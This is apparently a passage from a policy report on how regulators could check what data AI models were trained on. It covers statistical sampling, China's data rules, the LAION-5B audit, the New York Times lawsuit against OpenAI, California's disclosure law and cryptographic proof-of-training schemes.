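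The team first adapted many models using known numbers of pictures. For each layer of a new model, they found the known model whose changes were most similar, and the layers then voted on the answer:

| Possible numbers of pictures | Correct answers | Average error, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.48 |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 |

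The method only had to choose from a short list of possible sizes, so these results look better than they would if it had to estimate the size without a list. It also requires the fine-tuned parameters, the original model and a good idea of the training recipe. Just adding mirror images of the pictures during training reduced accuracy in the middle row from 86% to 60%.

Salama and colleagues leave pretraining datasets for future work. The largest set they tested had 1,000 pictures, while pretraining datasets contain trillions of tokens. To use the same approach at that scale, a regulator would have to train comparison models on datasets of many different sizes, at enormous cost. A version for language models might be able to estimate the size of a small fine-tuning set, but the s1 experiment suggested that the size of such a set is a poor indicator of capability.

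Measuring how much a model has memorised doesn't provide a token count either. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-family models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Models trained on larger datasets memorised more until they reached this limit, then began to rely more on general patterns.

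If the figure holds for much larger models, Llama 3.1 405B could memorise about 180 gigabytes. At four characters per token, its training text would be around 60 terabytes, over 300 times as much. A model that has reached its limit would memorise about the same amount whether its developer had used 10 trillion tokens or 20 trillion, so the amount mostly reflects the number of parameters.

Morris and colleagues also found formulas relating the success of membership inference to a model's capacity and the size of its dataset. In theory, an examiner could use such a formula in reverse to estimate the size of the dataset from how hard its texts are to detect. But the examiner would need texts that were definitely in the training data, and would have to know how often the developer repeated them. Banaei and colleagues' results for repeated papers show how much repetition alone can change the estimate.

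### Recovering the mixture

The tokenizer can reveal something about the mixture of languages and code in the training data. Most modern tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. If the text used to train the tokenizer is mostly code, for example, merges typical of code come early. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the order of merges to estimate the proportion of each kind of text. It needs only the tokenizer's list of merges, not the model, and it recovered known mixtures accurately in controlled tests.

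The method also works on commercial tokenizers. It estimates that about 60% of the data used to train the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers was code, and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English.

However, a developer can train the tokenizer on different data from the model. The analysis found that Meta had built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending GPT-3.5's, mainly for multilingual text, which it estimated at 48% of the tokenizer data. Meta reported that only 8% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were multilingual, so a regulator that relied on the tokenizer estimate would have overestimated the multilingual share of the pretraining data by a factor of six. Developers can also reuse an existing tokenizer unchanged, in which case it contains no information about their own data.

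Models may also learn roughly the order in which they processed their training data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, credit Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), among others, with showing this in language models. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were generally easier to detect in a 140-million-parameter model.

But the way the developer trains the model can hide this pattern. In Banaei and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, early and late documents were about equally detectable by the end. The adjustments made during training shrank over time, so early documents left a stronger trace at first and then lost most of it. An examiner also needs an ordered list of the data to look for such traces, so the traces could help to check a developer's records but not replace them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud,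 2023) uses a related effect to check records against copies of the model saved during training.

### Which thresholds could a regulator check this way?

Tests on finished models are most useful for thresholds that depend on whether a model was trained on a particular source. For example, a law might cover any model trained on a restricted virus dataset, or on answers from a named teacher model. If the regulator has the dataset, a fair comparison sample and access to token probabilities, a positive result could be strong evidence that the model was trained on that source. The largest models in these experiments had 12 billion parameters, so the same sample sizes may not be enough for a leading model.

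The law would also have to define what counts as using a source. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that an unused text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a paraphrase of a used text may contain the same sensitive information in different words. A safety rule should probably cover paraphrases, because a model can learn the same hazardous facts from either version, but most membership tests look for the exact text.

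A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The developer may have avoided the source, or may have rewritten it, used only a small part of it, or trained on it too few times to leave a clear trace. A regulator could estimate how likely the test is to miss a source by training a comparable open model on similar data, as Banaei and colleagues did, but the result might not apply to a closed model trained differently.

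None of these methods can check whether a model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. They also can't check a rule based on a share of the data, such as the American clause on models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A regulator that proved a developer had used a large protein database would still need to know how much other data the model was trained on.

They also cannot show that a developer used only the data it declared. An examiner can test only for sources that it thinks of and can obtain. Liu and Sharma point out that even if a model shows the expected traces of all its declared data, its developer may have added other data. A developer could therefore truthfully declare 9 trillion tokens, leave out another 3 trillion, and pass every test on the declared data.

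## Inspecting the dataset: samples, court orders and published summaries

If a developer hands over its dataset, the regulator doesn't have to infer the contents from the model. But the dataset may contain billions of documents, and inspectors can read only a few thousand. China's rules rely on random samples. Researchers at Stanford checked a public image dataset against lists of known illegal material, and newspapers suing OpenAI searched its training data under supervision. California asks developers only for a written summary.

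### China's limits on harmful data

China has numerical limits on the content of training data and a procedure for checking them. Both appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It covers 31 risks, including incitement against the state, pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. A company that offers a chatbot or similar service to the public must take these steps:

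1. Assess each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. Check the collected data again, with the same 5% limit.
3. Filter all the data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. Have people examine a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole dataset. At least 96% must be free of the listed risks.
5. Check a random sample of at least 10% of the dataset with keywords and classifiers. At least 98% must pass.

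The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report, which it submits when it registers the service with the authorities.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has covered the same topics since November 2025. It keeps the 5% limit and defines a source as a website domain, a data supplier, an open dataset or something similar. The 4,000-item and 10% samples now apply separately to text, images, audio and video, but they are now in an appendix marked "for reference". Assessors also pick at least 1,000 items from the data that the company collected itself and check whether the company recorded when and where it got each one.

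The standard's catalogue entry, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it probably carries more weight in practice. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the 2024 document set the criteria for the security assessment required by China's Interim Measures on generative AI, so a company that wants to register its service has good reason to meet the numerical requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, is unsure how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

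The procedure also has loopholes. A website where a fifth of the pages break the rules would fail on its own, but it might pass as a small part of a large open dataset. The 98% pass rate may be no stricter in practice than the 96% one, because automated tools miss some bad items. If they caught only half, a dataset with 4% bad content would appear to have 2% and would just pass both tests. The 2024 document doesn't prohibit a company from using the same classifier to filter the data and then to check it, in which case the check would find very little.

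These limits concern harmful content and have almost nothing to do with capability. Training on abusive forum posts instead of clean textbooks would make a model fail, whether it was powerful or weak. Under the 2024 document, companies should also watch for AI that could help someone write malware or create biological weapons, but the document sets no limit on data that might teach those skills. Lawmakers could still use the same procedure for a data-based threshold, for example to check whether virus data made up more than a set share of a dataset.

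### What a sample of 4,000 can find

A random sample of 4,000 items is large enough to check a limit of 4%. If p is the true share of bad items and n is the sample size, the typical error in the measured share is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 4,000, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The inspectors would expect 160 bad items, and 95% of samples would put the bad share between 3.4% and 4.6%. A dataset with 5% bad content would pass the 96% test about once in 500 attempts, while one with 3% would almost always pass. The size of the full dataset barely affects these figures.

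Rare material is much harder to find. The chance that a sample includes at least one item of a given kind is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one item in 10,000 is hazardous, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^4,000, or about 33%. Two inspections out of three would find nothing.

| Share of hazardous items | Expected number in 4,000 | Chance of finding at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | 160 | almost 100% | 74 |
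| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 98% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.004 | 0.4% | 3 million |

If an inspector needs a minute for each item, 4,000 items take about 67 hours. Three million would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work.

A clean sample therefore does little to rule out rare material. If inspectors find no hazardous documents among 4,000, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.075%. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens might contain 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, so it could still include up to about 11 million hazardous ones. Far fewer might be enough to affect a model's capabilities, since the s1 experiment improved a model's mathematics with only 1,000 examples.

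Inspectors are more likely to find small files if they sample each stage of training separately. A random sample of the whole dataset would almost certainly miss a post-training file of 1,000 examples, but one person could read the whole file in a few days.

They can also use a classifier to choose which documents to read. Suppose one document in a million is hazardous, and a classifier flags all of these along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a dataset of 15 billion documents, it would flag 15,000 hazardous documents and about 15 million harmless ones. About one flagged document in 1,000 would be hazardous, so a random sample of 4,000 flagged documents would have a 98% chance of including at least one, compared with 0.4% for a sample of the same size from the whole dataset. A real classifier would miss some hazardous documents, and the regulator would need good examples of hazardous text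 to train it.

### Matching images against a list

An audit of the image dataset LAION-5B shows how inspectors can find very rare items if they already know what they are looking for. LAION, a German non-profit, had published this index of about 5.8 billion images, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to Gizmodo, the index contains links to the images and information about each one, so users must download the images from the original websites.

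In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that LAION-5B included images of child sexual abuse. The audit combined four methods:

- A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Identical files have the same fingerprint, so researchers can compare a dataset with a list of known illegal images without having to look at them.
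- Microsoft's PhotoDNA makes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture.
- Nearest-neighbour searches find images that closely resemble ones already identified.
- Classifiers look for illegal images that are not on any list.

DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) reports that the team found more than 3,200 suspected images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported, and LAION took the dataset down. About one in 1.8 million images in the dataset was suspect, so a random sample of 4,000 would have had a 0.2% chance of including one.

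The real number was probably higher. IT World Canada notes that the report called its figure a significant undercount, partly because the lists of known images were incomplete and many links no longer worked.

The audit was possible because LAION had published its index. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) uses the case to argue for more openness, since the public learned of the problem only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. A regulator with legal access could run the same kind of check on a closed dataset. It could also give the developer a list of fingerprints to search for, without sharing the sensitive files.

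Fingerprint matching could work well for restricted pathogen data because the organisation that controls the data would have a complete copy and could fingerprint every record. Changing one letter of a genetic sequence would completely change its cryptographic hash, so the organisation could instead fingerprint every overlapping stretch of, say, 50 letters. One mutation would then affect at most 50 of these stretches, and the rest would still match. Ordinary text is harder to match because a developer can rewrite every sentence and keep the information. Matching also can't find hazardous material that nobody has put on the list.

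### Searching OpenAI's training data

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The case, now combined with about a dozen similar ones, is a rare example of outsiders searching a leading company's training data. It is about copyright, but a safety inspector would face many of the same practical problems.

Both sides described the arrangements in a joint letter to the court in November 2024. The News Plaintiffs (the *Times* and several other newspapers) had agreed to an inspection protocol with OpenAI on 4 October. OpenAI copied hundreds of terabytes of text to a storage system and provided a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, for searching it. The newspapers' lawyers and experts worked on OpenAI's laptops in one room in San Francisco. They could ask for extra software, but OpenAI decided what to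 install.

By 1 November they had spent 27 person-days there and found millions of their works. They complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI had shut down some of their searches. OpenAI replied that their consultants had overloaded the system with badly written searches, and that the interruptions stopped once they managed its resources better.

The newspapers wanted OpenAI to identify their content instead, and asked it to admit or deny using each of almost 20 million works. By OpenAI's count, this came to nearly 500 million separate requests. OpenAI objected that it could not easily identify the content either.

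On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' search results from one of two virtual machines. The newspapers' lawyers and experts said they had spent over 150 hours searching since 1 November. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure, according to SENSI's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

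OpenAI and the News Plaintiffs still disagree about whether OpenAI could have searched its training data at the start. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that it had no tools for doing so efficiently. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content by then, and that one of its employees revealed this under questioning in April 2026. Much of the evidence is redacted in the public version of the motion. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its abilities (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*) and says that it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on providing evidence (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

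The main question, whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, is still open. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide it without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers' claims now cover 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

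A regulator would have some advantages over the newspapers. To check a token threshold, it would only need to run a counting program over the data once. A content threshold would require searches like the newspapers', but legislators could make these easier by requiring developers to keep a searchable index of their training data. Inspectors could also store their results on their own computers, so the developer's engineers couldn't accidentally erase them.

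Developers would also have to preserve the data, because an inspector who arrives years after training may find that part of it no longer exists. OpenAI had deleted training datasets, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered its in-house lawyers to hand over internal messages about them, Law360 reported.

### California's public summaries

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires much less of developers than a court order does. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to the state's residents has had to post online a "high-level summary" of the training data that includes twelve kinds of information. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists among them the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serves the system's purpose, the types of data and the number of data points. Developers must also state when they collected the data and first used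 it, according to the law firm ECJ.

California lets developers give the number of data points "in general ranges", and only an estimate if a dataset keeps changing. If one developer counted documents and another counted tokens, they could report the same dataset as 15 billion and 15 trillion data points respectively. The EU's template for public summaries, by contrast, sets the same size bands for all developers.

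The law also names no penalty or enforcement procedure, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out. The law firm was unsure whether a description as general as "a large corpus of internet text and images" would comply.

The first summaries from large companies were not much more specific. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's summary as vague. In it, OpenAI mentions that it uses synthetic data and takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, and acknowledged that it might train on copyrighted and consumer data. The paper uses the term "specification gap" for this problem, where a company can publish the required document without providing the transparency the law was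 meant to bring.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in late 2025, arguing that it violates the company's constitutional rights, including freedom of speech, and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge accepted that xAI had the right to sue but found its trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land. In the order, the judge criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

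xAI appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical at a hearing on 18 November. They cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found. If summaries as vague as Google's satisfy the law, xAI has few secrets to lose by complying, but the public also has little to gain.

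A short summary can still be useful if it names a public dataset. If a developer had listed LAION-5B, for instance, outsiders could have examined the images themselves. They can't do this when the dataset is private. A summary might still help a regulator decide whose data to inspect first, but most summaries are too imprecise to show whether a model is above a data-based threshold.

### Is it the dataset that the developer used?

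Even a thorough inspection covers only the data that the inspectors receive. A Chinese company that assesses itself also chooses the files from which it draws the sample. A dishonest company could keep a clean version of its dataset for assessment and train its model on a different version. Assessors would compare the sample with records that the company itself wrote, so the comparison might not reveal the substitution.

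The problem can arise without any dishonesty. Websites change, so the images the Stanford team could reach through LAION's links in 2023 were not exactly the ones developers had downloaded earlier. Developers may also have filtered the images before training. The audit could therefore identify illegal images in the public index, but not which of them a particular model had learned from.

OpenAI's storage system held several times as much text as the roughly 60 terabytes estimated for Llama 3.1 405B, probably because it held data for several models. Finding an article there shows that OpenAI had a copy. To show that a particular model was trained on the article, the newspapers would also need reliable records of which files went into which training run, and how many times. California's summaries have the same weakness, since readers have to trust the developer's description of what it used.

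A text file contains no trace of the models trained on it, and tests on a finished model can't rule out that it was also trained on other data. To show that a dataset is everything a model was trained on, the developer would have to create evidence during training, starting with a cryptographic fingerprint of the data that it could not later change.

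## Proving the training data while training runs

A developer can commit to a fixed dataset before training by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data, called a commitment. For a large dataset, this is usually done with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which is the commitment. To show that a document belongs to a dataset of 15 billion documents, the developer reveals that document and about 34 hashes from the tree, and can keep everything else secret.

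The commitment only proves that the dataset existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. The developer must also show that training on this data, and on no other, produced the finished model. Choi and colleagues call a protocol for doing so a proof of training data. An inspector could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited. Practical schemes therefore check only a small part of each run, chosen so that the developer can't predict it.

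### Saved snapshots and repeated segments

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, outlined a scheme for enforcing many kinds of training rule, including limits on compute and bans on certain data:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each AI chip copies the model parameters in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of them where the developer can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the data in order, the settings, the random seeds and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved at intervals). It gives inspectors hashes of all this.
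3. Inspectors later read the hash from a chip and ask for the transcript of the run that produced those parameters.
4. They choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the first of each pair, they train on the data that the developer says it used next.
5. They compare the result with the second checkpoint. The two should be nearly identical, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

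If the developer commits to its data and settings at the start, it can't invent a transcript to fit the snapshots, because no snapshots exist yet.

Developers would be reluctant to give inspectors their data and models, so Shavit suggests running the checks on a small, isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The developer would load the real files there, the cluster would confirm that they match the hashes, and the inspectors would learn only whether the checks had passed.

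Shavit presents this design as a list of problems to solve. The idea of repeating chosen segments comes from proof of learning, a 2021 method meant to settle who owns a model. Regulators face a harder problem, because a developer that broke the rules would know its model's true history and might spend more on a false transcript than on the original training. No method had been proven to work against such a developer.

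### Checking what a model has just learned

Choi, Shavit and colleagues developed some of the missing tests and tried them on language models. They define a valid protocol as one that, with high probability, accepts a true transcript and rejects a false one, even if the developer spends any feasible amount of computing on the false one. Therefore, only one dataset should be able to produce the final model through honest training, and the checkpoints must come from training on that dataset.

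For the first requirement, the developer has to derive its random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r)

Here H is a public hash function, d1 to dn are the documents, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, which allows several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the documents. Changing a single bit of one document gives a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints. A developer therefore can't train on one dataset and afterwards adjust another to match those checkpoints.

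The second test uses the way models briefly overfit to recent training data. Choi and colleagues measure this with

memorisation of d = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The figure for a document jumps just after the model trains on it, then gradually falls. An inspector with the checkpoints can take a sample of documents and check whether each one's jump comes at the point recorded in the transcript. With a sample of 1% of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments that the inspector repeats.

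The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 updates. The team also examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The jump was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when updates become smaller.

| False transcript | What the tests found |
|---|---|
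| Two separate runs presented as one | A sudden large change in the parameters, and no memorisation of data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints between real ones | No jumps where the transcript predicted them |
| Declared data that the developer had left out | Too few documents with a jump, even when only 5% of a segment was missing |
| Undeclared extra data | Nothing from the memorisation test, but a difference when the team repeated the segment |

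Extra data is the hardest case, because an inspector can't measure memorisation of documents it doesn't know about. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from a different one. Both additions caused an unusually large change in the parameters, so the team could tell which segment to repeat. If a developer added data throughout the run, repeating a few random segments would probably reveal it. But the team says its tests would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments.

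That is a small problem for a token threshold, since hiding trillions of tokens would affect most of the run, but a much bigger one for a rule on hazardous content, where a small file could matter.

The protocol also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't derive a seed from data that doesn't exist yet. And the inspector needs the developer's data, code and parameters, as well as hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

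### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma built a system that records every update, so there are no long gaps between checkpoints for extra data to hide in. It also moves most of the work to the developer. Its steps are as follows:

1. Before training, the system records hashes of the initial model and of the program that performs each update.
2. Before each update, it records a fingerprint of the model's parameters, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide training) and a commitment to the next batch of data.
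3. After the update, it records the new fingerprint and hash.
4. It then calculates a random number from the records so far, which gives each update a 1% chance of selection. The developer has already committed to the data and the result, so it can't behave honestly only when a check is coming.
5. If the update is selected, the system restores the earlier model, repeats the update with the declared batch and compares the results.
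6. It signs the records and links them to the previous ones, so that altering one would break the chain.

At the end, a regulator checks that the chain is unbroken, that each update began where the last one finished, and that the finished model matches a fingerprint in the records. An ordinary processor can do this as the records arrive, so the regulator doesn't need a cluster of AI chips.

After each update, the system multiplies each table of parameters by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result, because hashing every parameter would be too slow. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the model that leaves this result the same must affect many parameters. Such a widespread change is easy to find when the system repeats an update.

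How well the random checks work depends mainly on the number of false updates, meaning updates that don't follow from the declared data. If the system checks each update with probability 1% and always recognises a false one when it checks it, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is

1 − 0.99^k

The middle column of the table assumes 10 million tokens per update.

| False updates | Tokens involved | Chance of catching at least one |
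|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 million | 26% |
| 100 | 1 billion | 63% |
| 300 | 3 billion | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 99.996% |

Three billion tokens is 0.02% of a 15-trillion-token run. If a developer declared 9 trillion tokens and hid another 3 trillion, no test on the finished model could rule that out. But the developer would need about 300,000 false updates, so its chance of escaping every check would be practically zero.

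Post-training can involve far fewer updates than pretraining, so checking only 1% of them may not be enough. A regulator could require the system to check every update in short post-training runs. That would roughly double the compute these runs need, but they use little compute compared with pretraining.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They replaced, added and removed training data without declaring it, and checked 1% of updates. The system detected all three kinds of change almost every time when the amounts were large enough to matter, judging by earlier research on data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data). The detection rates closely matched those the theory predicted. For comparison, they also ran Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, which could not reliably detect additions.

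In the reference run, which trained a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead was lowest when the chips spent a lot of time exchanging data, because the system could do much of its work during the exchanges. Large training runs involve many such exchanges, but nobody has measured the overhead on thousands of chips. If training still took 19% longer, a $70 million run would cost about $13 million more. Shavit expected companies to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

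The system's main weakness is that it runs on the developer's own computers. Its guarantees depend on a small, deliberately scrambled program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't imitate this program, extract its secrets or change it without breaking the chain. This engineering assumption is probably good enough for the public leaderboard of verified research models they have launched, but a regulator dealing with a rich company or a foreign government might want something stronger. The system can also run the signing program in a way that produces a mathematical proof of its behaviour, but the faster version they built relies on the scrambling.

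### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to model training. A developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that it correctly trained the model on the dataset, and the checker learns nothing more about either. The method doesn't need a trusted cluster, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

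However, the proof reveals the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this procedure is often a trade secret, but the checker needs it to verify the proof.

Computing time is the larger obstacle. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing methods mostly prove the entire training process, from the data and random seed to the final model. According to Liu and Sharma, an early system called *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. At the same rate per parameter, proving a single update of Llama 3.1 405B could take up to 11 hours, before allowing for its much larger batches.

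Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because only a small set of additional parameters changes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the developer commits to a dataset with every example labelled by source, licence and category. The developer then proves that each batch came from that dataset, that each update was calculated correctly, and that training stayed within a limit for each category. The paper reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per update and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. One pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would need 3,125 updates, which would take about 15 to 27 hours to prove one at a time.

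The category limits resemble a content threshold. A regulator could allow no more than 1,000 examples of virus data and receive proof that the developer had kept to the limit, without reading the data. But the proof relies on correct labels. If the developer labelled a virus paper as general science, the count would be wrong and the proof would still pass. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the labels, or the law would have to specify a classifier that assigns them.

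Some proofs that take less computation leave out most of the training process, and they establish different things. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving every training step, which could help to show that a developer had used an approved source. It is harder to show that the developer used nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how a finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds, however long the training had been. This is useful for checking a claimed test result, but it provides no evidence about the training data.

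### A design for the largest models

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could work for leading models if the developer proved only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. Earlier systems convert the model's arithmetic into a form that suits the proof, so they verify a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The new design would verify the chips' actual arithmetic, including rounding.

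Before training, the developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, the initial model, a private description of the training procedure and any limits it had promised to respect. An auditor would pick random examples from the dataset, and the developer would prove that it had correctly performed one complete update on them. During the run, the chips would hash intermediate results at every step. A separate device, ideally owned by the auditor, would hash the messages passing between the computers, giving the auditor evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

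The auditor would then choose steps at random and ask for proofs. To check a large table of results, it would pick 4,605 entries. If 1% of the table were wrong, the chance that all 4,605 were correct would be about 10^-20.

The promised limits could apply to total compute, the number of tokens, or the share of the data that a public classifier flags. For compute or tokens, each proof would include a running total and show that it was still below the limit. For flagged data, the auditor would estimate the share from a random sample of the committed dataset.

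Peigné and colleagues also calculate how many checks an auditor would need to detect undeclared data. If the developer trains on a times as much data as it declared, a share of 1/a of the batches will come from the declared dataset. The chance that Q randomly chosen batches include at least one undeclared one is

1 − a^(−Q)

| Actual data compared with declared data | Checks for about a 99% chance of detection |
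|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 |
| 2 times | 7 |
| 1.33 times | 16 |
| 1.1 times | 49 |

The third row shows the developer that declares 9 trillion tokens but uses 12 trillion. Sixteen checks would probably catch the undeclared data. As with the other sampling methods, detecting a very small addition would take many more checks.

The scheme would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from making the chips perform their calculations in the same order every time, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model and eight chips. The other figures are estimates. Proving one complete update would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost around $14,000, while an audit that only had to check a compute limit might cost $15,000 to $25,000.

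Nobody has built the system. Peigné and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a usable prototype would take about three years. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass of training with the chips' real arithmetic. No one has done this for a complete language model, and the first goal is a model with 1 million parameters. If such a proof were impossible, the team would have to redesign the protocol.

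The design also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. Llama 3.1 405B would qualify, but the five strongest models in the earlier comparison of token counts are all mixture-of-experts models.

Other assessments are similarly cautious about how soon such methods will be ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, rates proof-of-training methods as still needing research and development, though it came out before Training Witnesses. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, from November 2026, still treats the cost of generating proofs as the central difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, tentatively prefers repeating sampled calculations in isolated rooms, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs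 as a second option in case they mature (*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*).

### Which thresholds could use these records?

A token threshold is the easiest to certify. The scheme in Training Witnesses records roughly one hash for every token in each batch, so a regulator could count the tokens that the model processed. The regulator could probably also estimate the number of unique tokens, because repeated passages produce the same hashes. The law would still have to specify a tokenizer or count bytes, and proving the token count would not make it a better guide to capability.

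The same hashes could show that a listed item was absent. Each one covers a short run of consecutive tokens, so anyone with a passage can calculate its hash and look for it in the records. The organisation in charge of restricted pathogen data could do this for every sequence it holds, without seeing the rest of the developer's dataset. If the records were complete, finding no match would be much stronger evidence of absence than a negative result from a test on the finished model. However, like other forms of fingerprint matching, the search would miss rewritten text.

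A rule based on a share of the data, like the American clause on "primarily" biological sequences, would need an agreed way to classify each document. A random sample from the committed dataset would then give a reliable estimate of the share. A developer could in principle also prove the average quality score that a given classifier assigned to its dataset. But the proof would only show that the score was calculated correctly, not that it was a good measure of quality, and the filtering experiments suggest that no existing score is good enough.

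The origin of the data is even harder to prove, because a hash doesn't show who wrote a text. The owner of a teacher model could search the records for the model's answers if it had kept them and the developer had used them unchanged. For other synthetic data, the regulator would depend on the developer's labels or invoices.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception to the rule that the developer must commit to all its data first. Under Training Witnesses, the developer commits to each batch just before using it, so the commitments could in principle cover the model's attempts as they appear. Repeating an update would confirm that the model had learned from those attempts, but not where they came from. Peigné and colleagues suggest also committing to the random seeds used to generate the attempts, which would let an auditor reproduce them. They propose starting with problems whose answers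 can be checked, like those used to train DeepSeek-R1.

A record of further training would leave out the data used to train the original model, as Bielik's public summary does. A regulator would need a record from each developer in the chain, and one missing record would leave the total unknown.

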